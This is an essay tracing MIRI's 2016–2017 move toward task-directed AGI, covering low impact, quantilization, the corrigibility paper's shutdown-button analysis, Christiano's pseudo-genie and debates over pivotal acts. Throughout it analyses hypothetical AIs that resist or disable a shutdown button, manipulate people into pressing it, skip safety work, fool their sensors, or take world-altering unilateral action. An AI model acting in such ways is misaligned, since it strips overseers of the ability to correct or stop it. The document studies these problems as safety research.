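In March 2016, Yudkowsky wrote in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (2016) that "MIRI and related organizations have recently become more interested" in sponsoring technical work on the subject. In May, MIRI (2016) announced a research program on what to do if methods like present-day machine learning succeed in creating AGI. Much of the work would be about task-directed AI, which MIRI contrasted with Bostrom's Sovereign. MIRI released the full agenda in July, and its *New paper* (2016) put the agenda's share of the institute's research time at about half. In August, MIRI (2016) reported that two kinds of problem had become much higher priorities: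 how to specify the right goal, and how to keep an AI safe when the goal is slightly wrong.

The other half of the time still went to the older agenda, and the staff were openly unsure about the new one. In MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), Jessica Taylor, the new agenda's lead author, listed three assumptions behind it, including that "building task-directed AGI is a good idea". She was not confident that all three were true. Her 2016 slides for MIRI give building a million houses and curing cancer as examples of tasks. They exclude learning human values and then doing what people would consider good on reflection, which is close to a description of CEV.

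In a comment on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, LessWrong writer Eli Tyre recalled "an intentional switch" around 2016, though he was not confident of the year. By his account, MIRI had been trying to design a Sovereign that acts on CEV, and then wanted a corrigible AI with just enough skill in science and engineering to stabilize the world. His date fits MIRI's announcements, though Yudkowsky's own change of mind must have come somewhat earlier.

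### Painting a car pink

A task is limited, in Yudkowsky's sense, if an AI can finish it with bounded effort and resources. If an AI's goal is just to paint one car pink, it can paint the car and be done. If its goal is to be as certain as possible that the car is pink, it always has more to do, such as adding a second coat, getting a better camera to check the color, or posting a guard to keep other people's paint away. So Yudkowsky required that an AI's preference for the finished task not keep increasing with the effort it puts in.

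He also described a larger version, in which an AI paints every car on Earth pink and does nothing else. It should not paint everything pink to be sure of including whatever might count as a car, use white paint under a pink light because white is cheaper, or run over people who stand between it and a car. It should ask before it acquires new resources or develops new technology. It also needs an abort button that stops both the AI and any tiny machines it has built to do the painting.

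Even telling the AI what to paint is difficult. An AI that sees a picture of a pink car might take its goal to be pink pixels on its camera. In a comment, Christiano described a real case he had heard about from Chelsea Finn, a robotics researcher. Her group had trained a robot to recognize when a block was in a slot and then to put it there. The robot instead held the block far from the slot, in a position where it appeared in the camera images to be inside. Christiano thought the group had solved this by also giving the robot its joint positions.

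On Arbital, Yudkowsky gives four reasons why a Task AGI might be safer than a Sovereign:

- It can ask its users questions before and during the work.
- Its makers can try to hold its abilities down to what the task requires.
- The task ends.
- People may find it easier to explain how to cure cancer without killing the patients than to explain everything they value.

The first of these helps only if the AI notices that an order is ambiguous. Yudkowsky's example is a program that learns to spot camouflaged tanks from photographs. If all the photographs with tanks were taken on sunny days and all those without tanks on cloudy days, the program may learn to recognize sunshine. It would be confidently wrong and have no reason to ask anyone.

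One kind of Task AGI on Yudkowsky's list, the "behaviorist genie", would model human minds only in very limited ways but might understand matter well enough to invent nanotechnology. Such an AI could not run CEV, which consists largely of models of human minds, but the same limitation would make it worse at manipulating the people who give it orders.

### Low impact and mild optimization

An AI with a limited task can still do a lot of damage while carrying it out. People could try to teach it which side effects are bad, but what counts as bad depends on nearly everything they value. Yudkowsky hoped that "large" would be a much simpler idea than "bad", so that an AI could avoid most disasters by avoiding large side effects in general. He called this low impact.

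*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of an AI that builds a house for a homeless family and should not tear down the neighbors' houses for materials. Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and a co-author had proposed comparing the future in which the AI acts with the one in which it does nothing, and penalizing the difference. But this would also penalize the AI for the family living in the new house, so it could reduce its penalty by building the house and then keeping the family out.

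Taylor and colleagues suggested sorting effects by their causes. The house's builders probably intended the effects of the house existing, but probably not the effects of how the AI obtained the bricks. Taylor and colleagues admitted that this rule is imperfect, since a badly designed house may collapse, and the collapse is also an effect of the house existing.

Low impact can also go wrong if the AI pursues it too hard, for example by freezing everything within reach so that nothing changes. Yudkowsky therefore also wanted mild optimization, where an AI does a job reasonably well and stops. Bostrom had suggested an AI that accepts any plan with a good enough chance of success. Taylor and colleagues pointed out that if the AI needs a 99.9% chance of making a certain number of paperclips, the first plan it considers might be to make as many as physically possible, and it would accept that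 plan.

Taylor had proposed a different rule, quantilization, in which the AI picks at random from, say, the best 1% of its possible actions. Suppose one action in a million would be catastrophic. Even if all of these are among the best 1%, the AI has only a one in 10,000 chance of picking one. But if only one action in a billion would cure cancer, nearly all of the best 1% would fail. The AI would have to choose from the best billionth, and every action in that group could be catastrophic. Quantilization therefore protects people least on the difficult tasks for which they would most want an AGI.

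### "Insanely difficult"

Yudkowsky did not think any of this made AGI safe. He wrote that a Task AGI might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult" while leaving the AI strong enough for a pivotal act. Because he wrote only "might", his claim is compatible with the worry in the early drafts that a Task AGI only looks easier.

Yudkowsky also advised researchers to keep thinking about Sovereigns first, listing every problem a Sovereign raises and then checking which ones a particular Task AGI makes easier. He feared that people who started with limited tasks would drop problems too early. For example, the 2004 paper on CEV raised the possibility that an AI's detailed simulations of people might themselves be people. This problem is obvious for a machine that models all of humanity but easy to miss for one that paints a car. It applies to any AI that predicts its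 users closely enough, and Yudkowsky raised it again in his argument with Christiano.

Yudkowsky called moral hazard the obvious disadvantage of a Task AGI, and the page offers no remedy for it. The users face temptation for as long as they can give the AGI orders, whereas a Sovereign's builders face it mainly during development, when they may not yet have any special power. In 2004 he had wanted to let the programmers stop the machine but not steer it, but a Task AGI is steered by its users.

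In the comments on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Habryka said that Arbital's examples of pivotal acts do not sound much like taking over the world. A commenter who had taken part in MIRI's discussions replied by quoting the passage on moral hazard, which they read as "acknowledging massive power concentration". Habryka did not dispute this, and agreed that MIRI had considered whether concentrated power might be good because it would make a race less likely. He denied only that MIRI had planned to take over the world itself. He may be right about the examples, but the moral hazard comes from the other orders that users could give, since a group that could make an AI stop every rival project could probably make it do much else.

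### The shutdown button

Giving an AI a limited task does not make it willing to be shut down. Arbital's *Shutdown problem* uses the example of an AI that fetches coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if someone turns it off, so it has a reason to prevent the shutdown. The 2014 paper, which its authors presented at a workshop the following January, was an attempt to remove this reason.

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong set out four requirements for a corrigible AI. It must tolerate or help with its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off. It must not deceive or manipulate them. It must tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report the damage. And it must preserve the programmers' control when it modifies itself or builds other AIs. They considered failure to achieve corrigibility sufficient reason to give up on a project.

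They rejected two obvious solutions. The first is to make the AI uncertain about its goal, so that it learns from people. Suppose the programmers tell it to maximize people's inner satisfaction, and expect to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The AI will try to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more. But if anyone tries to turn it off to stop it from drugging people, it will still resist.

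The second is to penalize deception. An AI that has an incentive to mislead its programmers will then look for ways that the definition of deception doesn't cover. The paper compares this to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. The goal was an AI that never has an incentive to deceive.

They studied a simple case in three steps. The AI acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the AI acts again. Its normal goal is *N*, which may contain mistakes, and it has a second goal, *S*, which rewards shutting down. The authors wanted to combine the two so that the AI meets five conditions:

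1. It shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It does not try to prevent this.
3. It does not try to cause it.
4. It makes sure that any AI it builds will also obey the button.
5. Otherwise, it pursues *N*.

The simplest combination is to have the AI follow *N* until someone presses the button and *S* afterward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *N* is worth 100 points if nobody presses the button, that shutting down is worth 10 if somebody does, and that the chance of a press is one half. The AI expects 55 points. If it can disable the button and lose only one point by doing so, it expects 99, so it will disable it. Making shutdown worth 200 points creates the opposite problem, because the AI can then get 200 points by making sure someone presses the button, perhaps by doing something alarming.

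The programmers could set the value of shutdown to exactly 100, but the balance would not last. If the AI wins a lottery and can suddenly achieve much more, it again has a reason to protect itself. Armstrong's technique of utility indifference adjusts the balance automatically. If someone presses the button, the AI gets its points from *S* plus a compensation *f*, which depends on its earlier action *a*:

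*f*(*a*) = E[*N* | not pressed; *a*] − E[*S* | pressed; *a*]

Here E means the average the AI expects, given its action and whether anyone presses the button. In the example, *f* is 100 − 10 = 90. The AI gets 100 points if nobody presses the button and 10 + 90 = 100 if somebody does. Disabling the button would reduce its score to 99, so it leaves the button alone. After a press, nothing it does can change *f*, so it does best by following *S* and shutting down.

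This satisfies the first condition and removes the simple reasons for tampering with the button. But the AI now acts exactly as if it believed nobody will ever press the button, and that causes two failures.

The first concerns the machines the AI builds. Suppose it is writing software for heavy construction machinery. Making the machinery obey the shutdown button takes a little extra work, which reduces *N* from 100 to 99. If the AI skips that work and someone presses the button, the machinery keeps running, and *S* is −1,000. The compensation is then 100 + 1,000 = 1,100, which brings the total back to 100. The AI prefers 100 to 99, so it skips the work, however terrible the result of a failed shutdown would be. This happens because the formula subtracts *S*, so whatever reduces *S* increases the compensation by the same amount. A later explanatory page, *Utility indifference*, describes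 a closely related formula as flawed and warns against ever subtracting a utility function.

The paper illustrates the second failure with a coin toss. *N* is worth 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so an AI that only watches the toss expects 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the average for *N* when nobody presses it is 10. The compensation raises the value of the other case to 10 as well, so the AI expects 10 instead of 5 and builds the arm. More generally, such an AI would take wild gambles and arrange for its own shutdown whenever it lost. If it could not reach the button, it might commit itself to doing damage after every loss so that people would press it.

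The paper suggests that the coin problem might be fixable. The AI could ask what would have happened if nobody had pressed the button, instead of what usually happens when nobody does. After tails the answer is 0, so the AI gains nothing from the arm. The paper suggests that the problem with the machinery would be harder to fix, because the compensation that causes it is central to the method. Armstrong's own version avoids that failure, but it makes the AI act on false beliefs and take bad bets.

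They also had no definition of *S*. An AI constructing a building can't just let go of the cranes, and an AI that first has to dispose of dangerous materials must keep running for a while. They concluded that the problem was "wide-open" and that the eventual solution might look nothing like theirs.

The failure with the machinery depends on an AI that pursues every available point. A mild optimizer that accepts 99 would have no strong reason either to skip the extra work or to do it. So a limited task may make corrigibility somewhat easier to achieve, but that relies on mild optimization, which was an unsolved problem on the 2016 agenda.

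### Progress since 2015

Later researchers have tried to solve the problem or get around it. Holtman (2019), in a formal study of corrigibility for AGI, pointed out that a self-driving car is easy to make corrigible, because engineers can give it an emergency off switch that it can neither damage nor keep people away from. Much more capable systems are harder to make corrigible. He also warned that people might not survive the discovery of a flaw in an AI's goal, so even a corrigible AI needs the safest goal its makers can write. If he is right, it would still be worth giving an AI a limited task after somebody solved corrigibility.

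*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes building AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. Goldstein and Robinson argue that developers could train such an AI by reinforcement learning and that it would lack some of the usual reasons for seeking power. It could also serve as a trip wire, because an AI that had become dangerously capable might reveal this by shutting itself down. The obvious danger, which Soares and colleagues had described, is that the AI manipulates people into shutting it down. Goldstein and Robinson argue that developers can overcome this problem.

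Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proved that an agent can be corrigible in the off-switch game, a simple model of an AI that a person may turn off. The agent has five separate goals: to defer to people, keep the switch accessible, tell the truth, have a low impact, and do its task for a limited reward. The goals' weights are so far apart that no gain on a less important goal can make up for a loss on a more important one. If the task is worth at most 1 point and keeping the switch accessible is worth 100, the agent will always do the extra work on the construction machinery to keep the switch accessible.

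Nayebi's proof answers the question of how much an AI should give up to keep its off switch working, which Soares and colleagues had left open. They had also warned against telling an AI to preserve the switch no matter what, since it might waste resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. Whether a strict ranking of goals has this effect depends on how the developers define each goal. Yudkowsky's plans for a Task AGI also include low impact and a limited reward, so Nayebi's result supports the idea that these properties belong together.

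The guarantee applies to an agent that actually has these five goals, but developers don't write goals into language models as separate formulas. They train a model and then try to work out what it has learned. MIRI's question of whether training produces the intended goal or only the intended behavior therefore remains open. By 2022, Yudkowsky had come to think corrigibility looked unworkable too.

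### Christiano's pseudo-genie

Christiano accepted that people might want to start with an AI that follows orders, but he did not see why it should keep asking for them. In the comments on Arbital, he called his design, which mostly predicts its user's instructions, a "pseudo-genie". He thought people could build one from any Task AGI that works safely with human involvement. Whenever the original would ask its user something, the pseudo-genie asks only with a small probability and otherwise acts on the answer it predicts.

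His weaker claim was that a pseudo-genie will not fail catastrophically unless it predicts its user wrongly or the original would have failed too. His stronger claim was that, if the user behaves sensibly, the wrong prediction would have to be obviously and badly wrong. He set aside one exception, in which the AI could suspect that it is in a simulation where a hostile superintelligence is about to replace the user, and so predict very strange instructions.

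If Christiano was right, a design that asks its users what they want, rather than predicting their answers, provides "relatively little safety at a great cost". People have to take part in every medium- or long-term decision. They may need advice from other AIs, which will also need decisions from people. If every decision required three more at the next level, a single decision would lead to 3⁵ = 243 decisions five levels down. A competitor whose AI predicted the answers would avoid these delays.

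Yudkowsky did not think his design would be at a disadvantage in computing power. The commenter who had taken part in MIRI's discussions also remembered that people there expected the first AGI to be so far ahead of its competitors that it could be much less efficient than possible and still keep its lead. MIRI needed an AI that would stay ahead long enough to finish one task, whereas Christiano wanted one that could keep competing. If others catch up within about two years, as Yudkowsky later estimated, a slow and careful AI might finish a task in that time, but it could not compete with them for long afterward.

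Christiano also saw little hope that an AI could avoid doing harm without good predictions of what people would call harm. Yudkowsky replied that an AI could avoid needless effects of every kind and tell its user about any large ones it still expected. Such an AI should be able to get someone a burrito without predicting what people would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society. Yudkowsky accepted that it would sometimes avoid harmless things and ask unnecessary questions, but he thought this approach was "plausibly a LOT easier, though still not easy" compared with predicting everything people want.

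Yudkowsky also questioned what counts as an obvious mistake. Suppose a person can look into ten barrels but an AI cannot. The first nine contain red balls, so the AI predicts that the person will say "red" about the tenth, which actually contains white balls. The prediction was reasonable given the AI's evidence, but the person finds it absurd. He thought human values could present many such problems, since people's answers in familiar cases don't settle what they would say in a new one.

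Small errors might also add up. Suppose a user has a 1% chance of raising a particular important objection in any round of orders. Over a hundred rounds, a real user has about a 63% chance of raising it at least once. A pseudo-genie that always acts on the likeliest answer will never predict the objection, even though each of its predictions is sensible. An AI that sampled its predictions in proportion to their probability would avoid this failure, but Yudkowsky worried more broadly about small differences that nobody had thought of. He compared the problem to a space shuttle that one O-ring at the wrong temperature can destroy.

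By the end of the exchange, Yudkowsky mostly accepted the weak claim, as long as the AI's predictions were accurate and not just reasonable given the evidence. But he expected that most of the Task AGIs worth building would be unable to predict people that reliably at the most critical moments. Christiano still doubted that low impact was the easier problem. He thought the dangerous errors were ones no sophisticated person would make when predicting someone else.

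The same disagreement runs through the comments on Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*. Christiano wanted to turn nearly every item on the list into something an AI could learn. For instance, an AI could learn to avoid plans with huge side effects if people rejected them. He pointed out that learning had usually done better than hand-written rules. He also thought researchers should work first on whatever an AI could not learn, because later researchers would have better learning systems for the rest. He considered it an empirical question which of them was right.

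Yudkowsky worried that the answer might come too late. A small model might seem to have learned a concept perfectly because its tests resembled its training, and nobody would discover the mistake until an AI was powerful enough for it to be fatal. He did not object to trying both approaches in parallel. In the comments on *Low impact*, he said he would be a lot less worried if developers could train an AI on a simple concept that covered everything an AGI should not do, still allowed a pivotal act, and held up when a powerful AI searched for loopholes.

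Developers have since gone mostly in Christiano's direction, and language models now understand people well enough to make his pseudo-genie more plausible than it was in 2015. This understanding is weaker evidence about the loopholes, because a model that predicts people's objections well in ordinary conversations may still misjudge plans from an AI that has searched through billions of them for one the model would approve.

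## Minimal pivotal tasks and MIRI's 2017 strategy

An AGI that could only paint cars would be fairly safe, but Yudkowsky thought it would be useless because other developers would soon have the same technology, and one of them would build something stronger. He wrote in *AGI Ruin* that a sponge is very safe too, but building one does not stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. When people proposed that developers use AI only for some seemingly harmless purpose, he nearly always answered that the purpose required more dangerous thinking than it appeared to, or that achieving it would leave other laboratories free to carry on.

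He therefore wanted the first AGI to perform a pivotal act, and the act had to be very large. In the comments on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, the participant in MIRI's discussions recalled suggesting using AI to make billions of dollars. The reply was that the act had to be "much bigger than that to fix the game board". Money alone would not let a very rich laboratory keep its competitors from building a dangerous AGI.

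Yudkowsky argued that developers face a deadline and have only one chance. He called that chance the "first critical try", when developers first operate an AI so capable that nobody could undo a failure of alignment. Developers can learn from the failures of weaker systems, but a failure at this level would kill the people who could have learned from it. He thought either difficulty alone would be a terrible threat by historical standards. He expected that an agreement among all the powerful developers to hold back would only delay the deadline, unless progress in both chips and software stopped worldwide. A successful pivotal act would remove the deadline and give people time to work on harder problems such as CEV.

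### "Burn all GPUs"

GPUs are the chips that developers use to train and run most advanced AI. "Burn all GPUs" is Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act, although he says he does not advocate it. An AI that did this would have to find chips across a very complicated world, which he thinks would make it needlessly hard to align. He uses the example as "a mild overestimate" of the power it would take to stop everyone else. When somebody proposes an alignment method, he asks whether it would work on an AI that could shut down all the GPUs in the world. Many proposals fail this test because the AI is too weak for the job or, if it is strong enough, no longer easy to align.

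Yudkowsky also wanted an example he could truthfully say he was not proposing. He believed that every known pivotal act was outside what people will discuss in public, and he expected this to continue. As a result, readers don't know which acts he compared, so they can't tell whether some other act needs far less power than burning GPUs, which would make his test too strict.

Some people hoped for a pivotal act easy enough for an AI too weak to do any harm. Yudkowsky thought no such act exists. If people could stop all dangerous AGI projects by themselves, he argued, they should do it now instead of waiting for AI. They can't, because their opponents are about as capable as they are and don't want to be stopped. The AI would therefore have to do something people could not work out for themselves, and he did not think an AI that could do this would be weak enough to be safe. His example was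 letting GPT-4 loose on Twitter to offer scientifically literate arguments about everything, which he thought would be "cool" but would not prevent anyone from building AGI.

This argument overlooks that AI could help by doing ordinary work faster, more cheaply and in greater quantity, without having any idea that is beyond a person. For example, a group of governments with too few inspectors to enforce an agreement on AI might manage if software did most of the inspecting. But thousands of fast systems working together may not be weak in Yudkowsky's sense, and the example assumes an agreement, which he expected would only delay the danger. Nobody has yet proposed a convincing weak pivotal act of this kind.

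### The least dangerous act that is enough

On Arbital, Yudkowsky proposed the principle of minimality, a rule for choosing among pivotal acts. Making the first AGI slightly more powerful also makes it slightly more dangerous, so it should carry out the least dangerous plan that prevents the next AGIs from destroying the world. He measured a plan's danger by the thinking it requires from the AI, rather than by how risky the physical actions look. By this measure, blasting a tunnel through a mountain might be safer than persuading a parliament, because persuasion requires a detailed model of human minds.

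He applied the same rule to the AI's internal reasoning. An AI that sometimes needs a dangerous kind of reasoning should use it as rarely as possible. For example, it might normally look for solutions within a single field, such as chemistry. It would need the programmers' permission to search every field at once, and they would check the results before the AI continued.

Like having fewer layers, needing fewer abilities helps because the chances of success multiply. If developers have, say, a 95% chance of aligning each ability, they have about a 77% chance of aligning all of them when there are five and about a 36% chance when there are 20.

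But abilities do not come in separate pieces like this. Yudkowsky's example in *AGI Ruin* is that nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. An AGI that could perform a pivotal act would also be able to kill everyone, and its makers would have to design it so that it didn't. He compares it to a nuclear reactor core, which melts down unless people actively maintain the conditions that keep it safe.

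Because he thought the alternative was near-certain extinction, he would accept an AGI that could complete a pivotal engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He expected that anyone who got that far could reduce the risk to under 5% with only slightly more effort.

### Reasoning backward from a good future

MIRI adopted much of this reasoning as an institution in 2017. That April, MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reported that senior staff now took an early arrival of AGI more seriously. One reason was that DeepMind's AlphaGo had gone in a few months from being unable to beat even the weakest professional Go players to dominating the best. Staff concluded that AI might need fewer new ideas to rival people in other fields too. On average, they gave AGI a moderately higher chance of arriving before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier,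 but still saw a medium to high chance that it would not. They also promised several essays on strategy, including one on task-directed AGI and how to limit it.

In its yearly appeal for donations in December, MIRI (2017) summarized its strategic thinking as a list that runs backward in time. The staff started from the outcome they wanted, asked how it would most likely come about, and repeated the question until they reached something people could do now.

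1. **Good long-run outcomes.** Humanity works out what the best possible future would be, taking all sentient beings into account, and brings it about. MIRI thought people could say very little about this future with confidence. Anyone who rushed to lock in one idea of it would probably make catastrophic mistakes, both in choosing the goal and in carrying it out.
2. **A stable period.** People need time to gain the knowledge and abilities that will let them reach sound conclusions about the long run.
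3. **An end to the acute risk period.** They won't have that time while some actor could destroy the world with AGI. MIRI expected irreversible decisions made under such pressure to end in disaster, so it wanted to remove the danger first.
4. **A risk-reducing technology.** Something has to end the danger, and MIRI thought several future technologies could do it.
5. **Task-based AGI.** MIRI expected AGI to arrive before any other technology that could end the acute risk period. If early AGI could be used safely at all, a project could have it automate a fairly small set of science and engineering tasks that would be enough.
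6. **Minimal aligned AGI.** The developers build an aligned system with only the capabilities they need to end the acute risk period. MIRI expected alignment to be very hard already, and thought each extra capability would make it considerably harder.
7. **An adequate project that understands its system.** The project has enough of a lead to spend a long time on safety, and its developers know how the AGI solves problems and what each part of it is doing.
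8. **Steering toward designs that are easier to align.** Leading researchers choose such designs early. MIRI thought that with most other approaches, developers could not align the AGI afterward without a delay of several years.

MIRI's own research belonged to the last step. MIRI studied gaps in the field's understanding of reasoning and decision-making, and hoped to pass useful ideas on to the groups that would build AGI.

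MIRI does not name CEV in the list. It comes closest when it says the stable period might involve "solving the full alignment problem for fully autonomous AGI systems". Such systems could include a Sovereign acting on CEV, but MIRI mentions full alignment only as an example of what the period might involve, alongside decision-makers developing better judgment. The strategy allows for a later attempt at CEV but does not commit anyone to one.

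The warning about locking in a conception of the good also fits CEV poorly, because Yudkowsky designed CEV to spare its programmers that choice. MIRI's concern about choosing the wrong goal therefore applies only to the starting definition of "volition", but its concern about carrying out the goal badly still applies in full. Its case for waiting is strongest against programming in a particular vision of utopia, and depends more on the technical difficulties when applied to CEV.

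The list also relies on the character of the people in charge. MIRI wanted the project to have strong security, keep its research private, have "trustworthy command" and be committed to the common good. It also asked for enough resources, a careful attitude to security and a heavy emphasis on alignment. It believed no existing project met all these conditions. In 2004, Yudkowsky had looked for a design that would give the programmers no special influence. A Task AGI does give its users special influence, so the 2017 strategy had to require good people in charge.

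The demand for understanding was at least as hard to meet. MIRI wanted developers to be able to state and check every basic assumption behind their belief that the system was safe, as security experts can explain why a well-built program has no unforeseen weaknesses. It also wanted them to change the system only in ways that let them keep doing so. Companies that train a large language model and then study what it has learned work in roughly the opposite order. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI expected policy and communications to be a higher priority than research.

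### What readers got wrong

Bensinger wrote *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* (2018) after several people misread the list, at least two of them as MIRI's own plan. He explained that it described what MIRI would be "least surprised to see happen in the world" if things went well. MIRI was trying to reduce its own confusion about the last step, not to develop AGI.

This makes the list different from a plan or a forecast. The likeliest way for a badly losing team to win may still be very unlikely. Likewise, MIRI could consistently believe that an adequate project was the most plausible route to a good future and that there would probably be no such project. In a footnote, it added that other routes were less probable but still deserved some of the world's resources.

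Bensinger's correction also departs from MIRI's 2013 mission statement, which said MIRI would build a smarter-than-human AI itself if necessary. Habryka's recollections leave some doubt about how complete the change was. In the comments on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, he said that MIRI's research was confidential by default for four or five years. He knew much less about that period, and found it plausible that MIRI was then aiming much more at building an aligned AI itself. He was guessing, and Bensinger's statement is the only direct evidence from MIRI, but outsiders could not check it against the confidential research.

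The other misreading came from the phrase "minimal aligned AGI", which at least two people read as "minimally aligned AGI". They thought MIRI was telling developers to do as little alignment work as possible and then switch the system on, or to keep it weak instead of making it safe. Bensinger replied that developers should make alignment their top priority, build in far more safety than seems necessary, and also keep the system's capabilities to a minimum. A good design should work, or fail safely, even if the AI turns out to be much smarter than anyone intended.

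A commenter asked whether developers who expect an unsolved problem to appear only in a more powerful system could run their AI well below that level. Bensinger thought they would be "in a really bad state" if they had to rely on this with their first AGI. Like Yudkowsky, he preferred an AI that never searches for dangerous plans. An AI that searches for them and fails only because it has too little hardware becomes dangerous as soon as somebody gives it a bigger computer.

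Another commenter doubted that a minimal AGI makes sense, and compared intelligence to arithmetic. People either understand arithmetic and can build a perfect calculator, or don't and will build a hopeless one, so a minimal calculator is hard to imagine. If there is a simple recipe for intelligence, the first AGI might likewise be close to the highest possible intelligence from the start. Developers could still limit what such a system works on, as Bensinger preferred, but planning to build a weak one would give them little protection.

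### One step, two or three

In the 2017 text, MIRI promised more detail "in the near future". Issa Rice, who followed the institute's strategy closely, expected to find it in the November 2018 update but did not. When Rice asked about it under Bensinger's post, Bensinger said that some of the topics were sensitive and that MIRI had repeatedly failed to word its thoughts in a way it was comfortable publishing. He did not expect a big essay on the subject within six months.

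He did explain two of the conditions for an adequate project. MIRI used "trustworthy command" to mean that everyone in charge understands how difficult and dangerous alignment is, and that nontechnical leaders won't object if the technical leaders need to delete the code or abandon the project. Commitment to the common good included concern for people alive today and for the very long term, and enough moral humility not to carry out every idea that sounds good.

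Rice replied with a more basic complaint about the number of steps in MIRI's plan. MIRI had at first wanted to build a Sovereign, then a Task AGI followed by a Sovereign, and now seemed to want a minimal aligned AGI before both. Rice saw no reason why three steps should be the right number, and did not think MIRI had explained even the change from one step to two, a point Rice credited Wei Dai with making earlier.

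The third step is probably a misunderstanding. MIRI gives minimal aligned AGI and task-based AGI the same job, which is to end the acute risk period. "Task-based" describes the kind of orders the system follows and "minimal" describes how capable it is, so the natural reading is that developers build a single system at step 6 and use it at step 5. Because the list runs backward, minimal aligned AGI looks like a separate system that developers build before task-based AGI. Rice had considered something close to the single-system reading, and MIRI could have settled the question in a sentence.

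The complaint about the change from one step to two is fairer. Yudkowsky had published most of the reasons on Arbital, but those were his own pages, and MIRI had not presented his arguments as its reasons for changing strategy. In the December text, MIRI argues that people should not make irreversible decisions about the long run while they are in danger and short of time. But it describes the two-stage plan as its current view and does not mention that it ever held a different one.

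*AGI Ruin*, again published under Yudkowsky's name, later gave more of the reasoning. A careful team can't simply work on CEV until it is ready, because there is a deadline. The team should attempt something easier because it gets only one critical try, but the task can't be trivial because it has to stop other projects. Together, these points make a fairly complete argument for having two steps.

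They do not explain what changed MIRI's mind around 2016. In April 2017, staff reported that they had come to expect AGI sooner since the previous August. This may have strengthened the new strategy, but it came too late to have started it. MIRI had announced its research on task-directed AI in May 2016, and the April update says that MIRI was already moving in that direction. Wei Dai's later explanation, that MIRI learned how hard alignment was, fits the Arbital pages better, but it is an outsider's reconstruction, so Rice's complaint remains partly justified.

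### One laboratory or many

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, objected to having one institution carry out a pivotal act. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022), he agreed with Yudkowsky that no weak action by a single actor would be enough. Yudkowsky concluded that developers need a very powerful AI they can trust, while Critch concluded that no single actor should try, because forcing such a large change on the world is too dangerous.

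Critch argued that intending to perform a pivotal act does damage long before anyone carries it out. If a laboratory plans to burn the world's GPUs, its competitors will fear that it may destroy the world by mistake, and will hurry to perform a pivotal act first. The laboratory also needs employees who are willing to violate other companies' property and other countries' borders. Its chief executive would have to wonder whether one of them might leave with a copy of the AGI on a thumb drive and use it for their own idea of the greater good. Critch was glad that no successful AI laboratory was planning to do this, at least on its own.

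Critch still wanted the world to change course. He distinguished a pivotal outcome, meaning a much safer world, from a pivotal act, in which one actor imposes that outcome. Many companies and governments could instead each contribute part of the change, which he called a pivotal process. His example was an "AI immune system", a far more secure internet combined with devices that physically shut down equipment running rogue AI. Different organizations could design, build and install the devices in different places. He did not claim that this would succeed, but he thought it would be safer than a pivotal act because the world would change piece by piece, and easier because it would not constantly alarm everybody else.

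Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would control the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how alarming any such outcome is. Another commenter asked what a system in the United States would do if it detected a rogue AI in China or Russia. These questions show that dividing the work among many actors does not make the result gentler, though they don't address Critch's argument about fear and racing.

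It may not make the work technically easier either. In the same discussion, a commenter pointed out that a system for detecting rogue AI has to catch it without shutting down ordinary computers. The system needs frequent updates to stay accurate as AI improves, and a clever AI could attack the people who write them. Critch had set aside whether his example would work, because he was concerned with who should bring it about. But if any adequate outcome takes this much skill, the participants in a pivotal process may need a powerful aligned AI too.

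Bensinger objected more to restricting the search. He would choose a process if it were the option most likely to succeed, but he did not want people to rule out single acts in advance. He feared that complicated proposals with many participants would have flaws that were hard to see and would end up designed by committee. He also distinguished two meanings of "safer", since a rule can make a project less likely to cause harm and still leave the world worse off. When American regulators blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the harm from bad tests, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Similarly, a careful AGI project might make itself safer by accepting delays, but a careless one could then overtake it.

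Bensinger favored slowing down the whole field, but he opposed adding unnecessary steps for the most careful project once it was building its AGI, because he expected careful projects to be much slower than careless ones already. This worry is reasonable if the lead is a few months. But MIRI's 2017 list requires a lead large enough for a long period of safety work, and a project with that much time could probably spend some of it negotiating with governments and competitors. A lead too short for negotiation is probably also too short for the safety work, which would put the project outside MIRI's main scenario.

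The secrecy MIRI wanted from an adequate project makes Critch's objection stronger. Competitors would know the project existed and was meant to change the world, but would not be able to see how careful it was. But MIRI never required the project to be a single company. It thought AGI might be developed by anything from a small startup to a large multinational collaboration, and a collaboration that included the main competitors would give them less reason to race.

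People also use the term "pivotal act" more loosely than Critch did. In 2025, Habryka applied it to an international ban on AI, which would require many governments to cooperate and is close to what Critch called a pivotal process. If the term is used this loosely, much of the dispute is about what to call things.

One commenter on Critch's post thought the real disagreement was about whether small changes add up. People who focus on single decisive actions may overlook a program that persuades a fifth of AI developers each year to take safety seriously. Bensinger expected the first AGI systems to destroy the world within a few years unless something pivotal happened first, which would leave gradual improvements very little time to work after AGI arrives.

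## Who was to carry out the extrapolation, and when

Whether one laboratory or many governments ended the danger, somebody would still have to decide what to do with the stronger AI that people could build afterward. On Arbital, Yudkowsky suggests that everyone inside a project might accept CEV as the target for their second AI, once a Task AGI has done its job. They would agree on this before any of them controlled an AGI.

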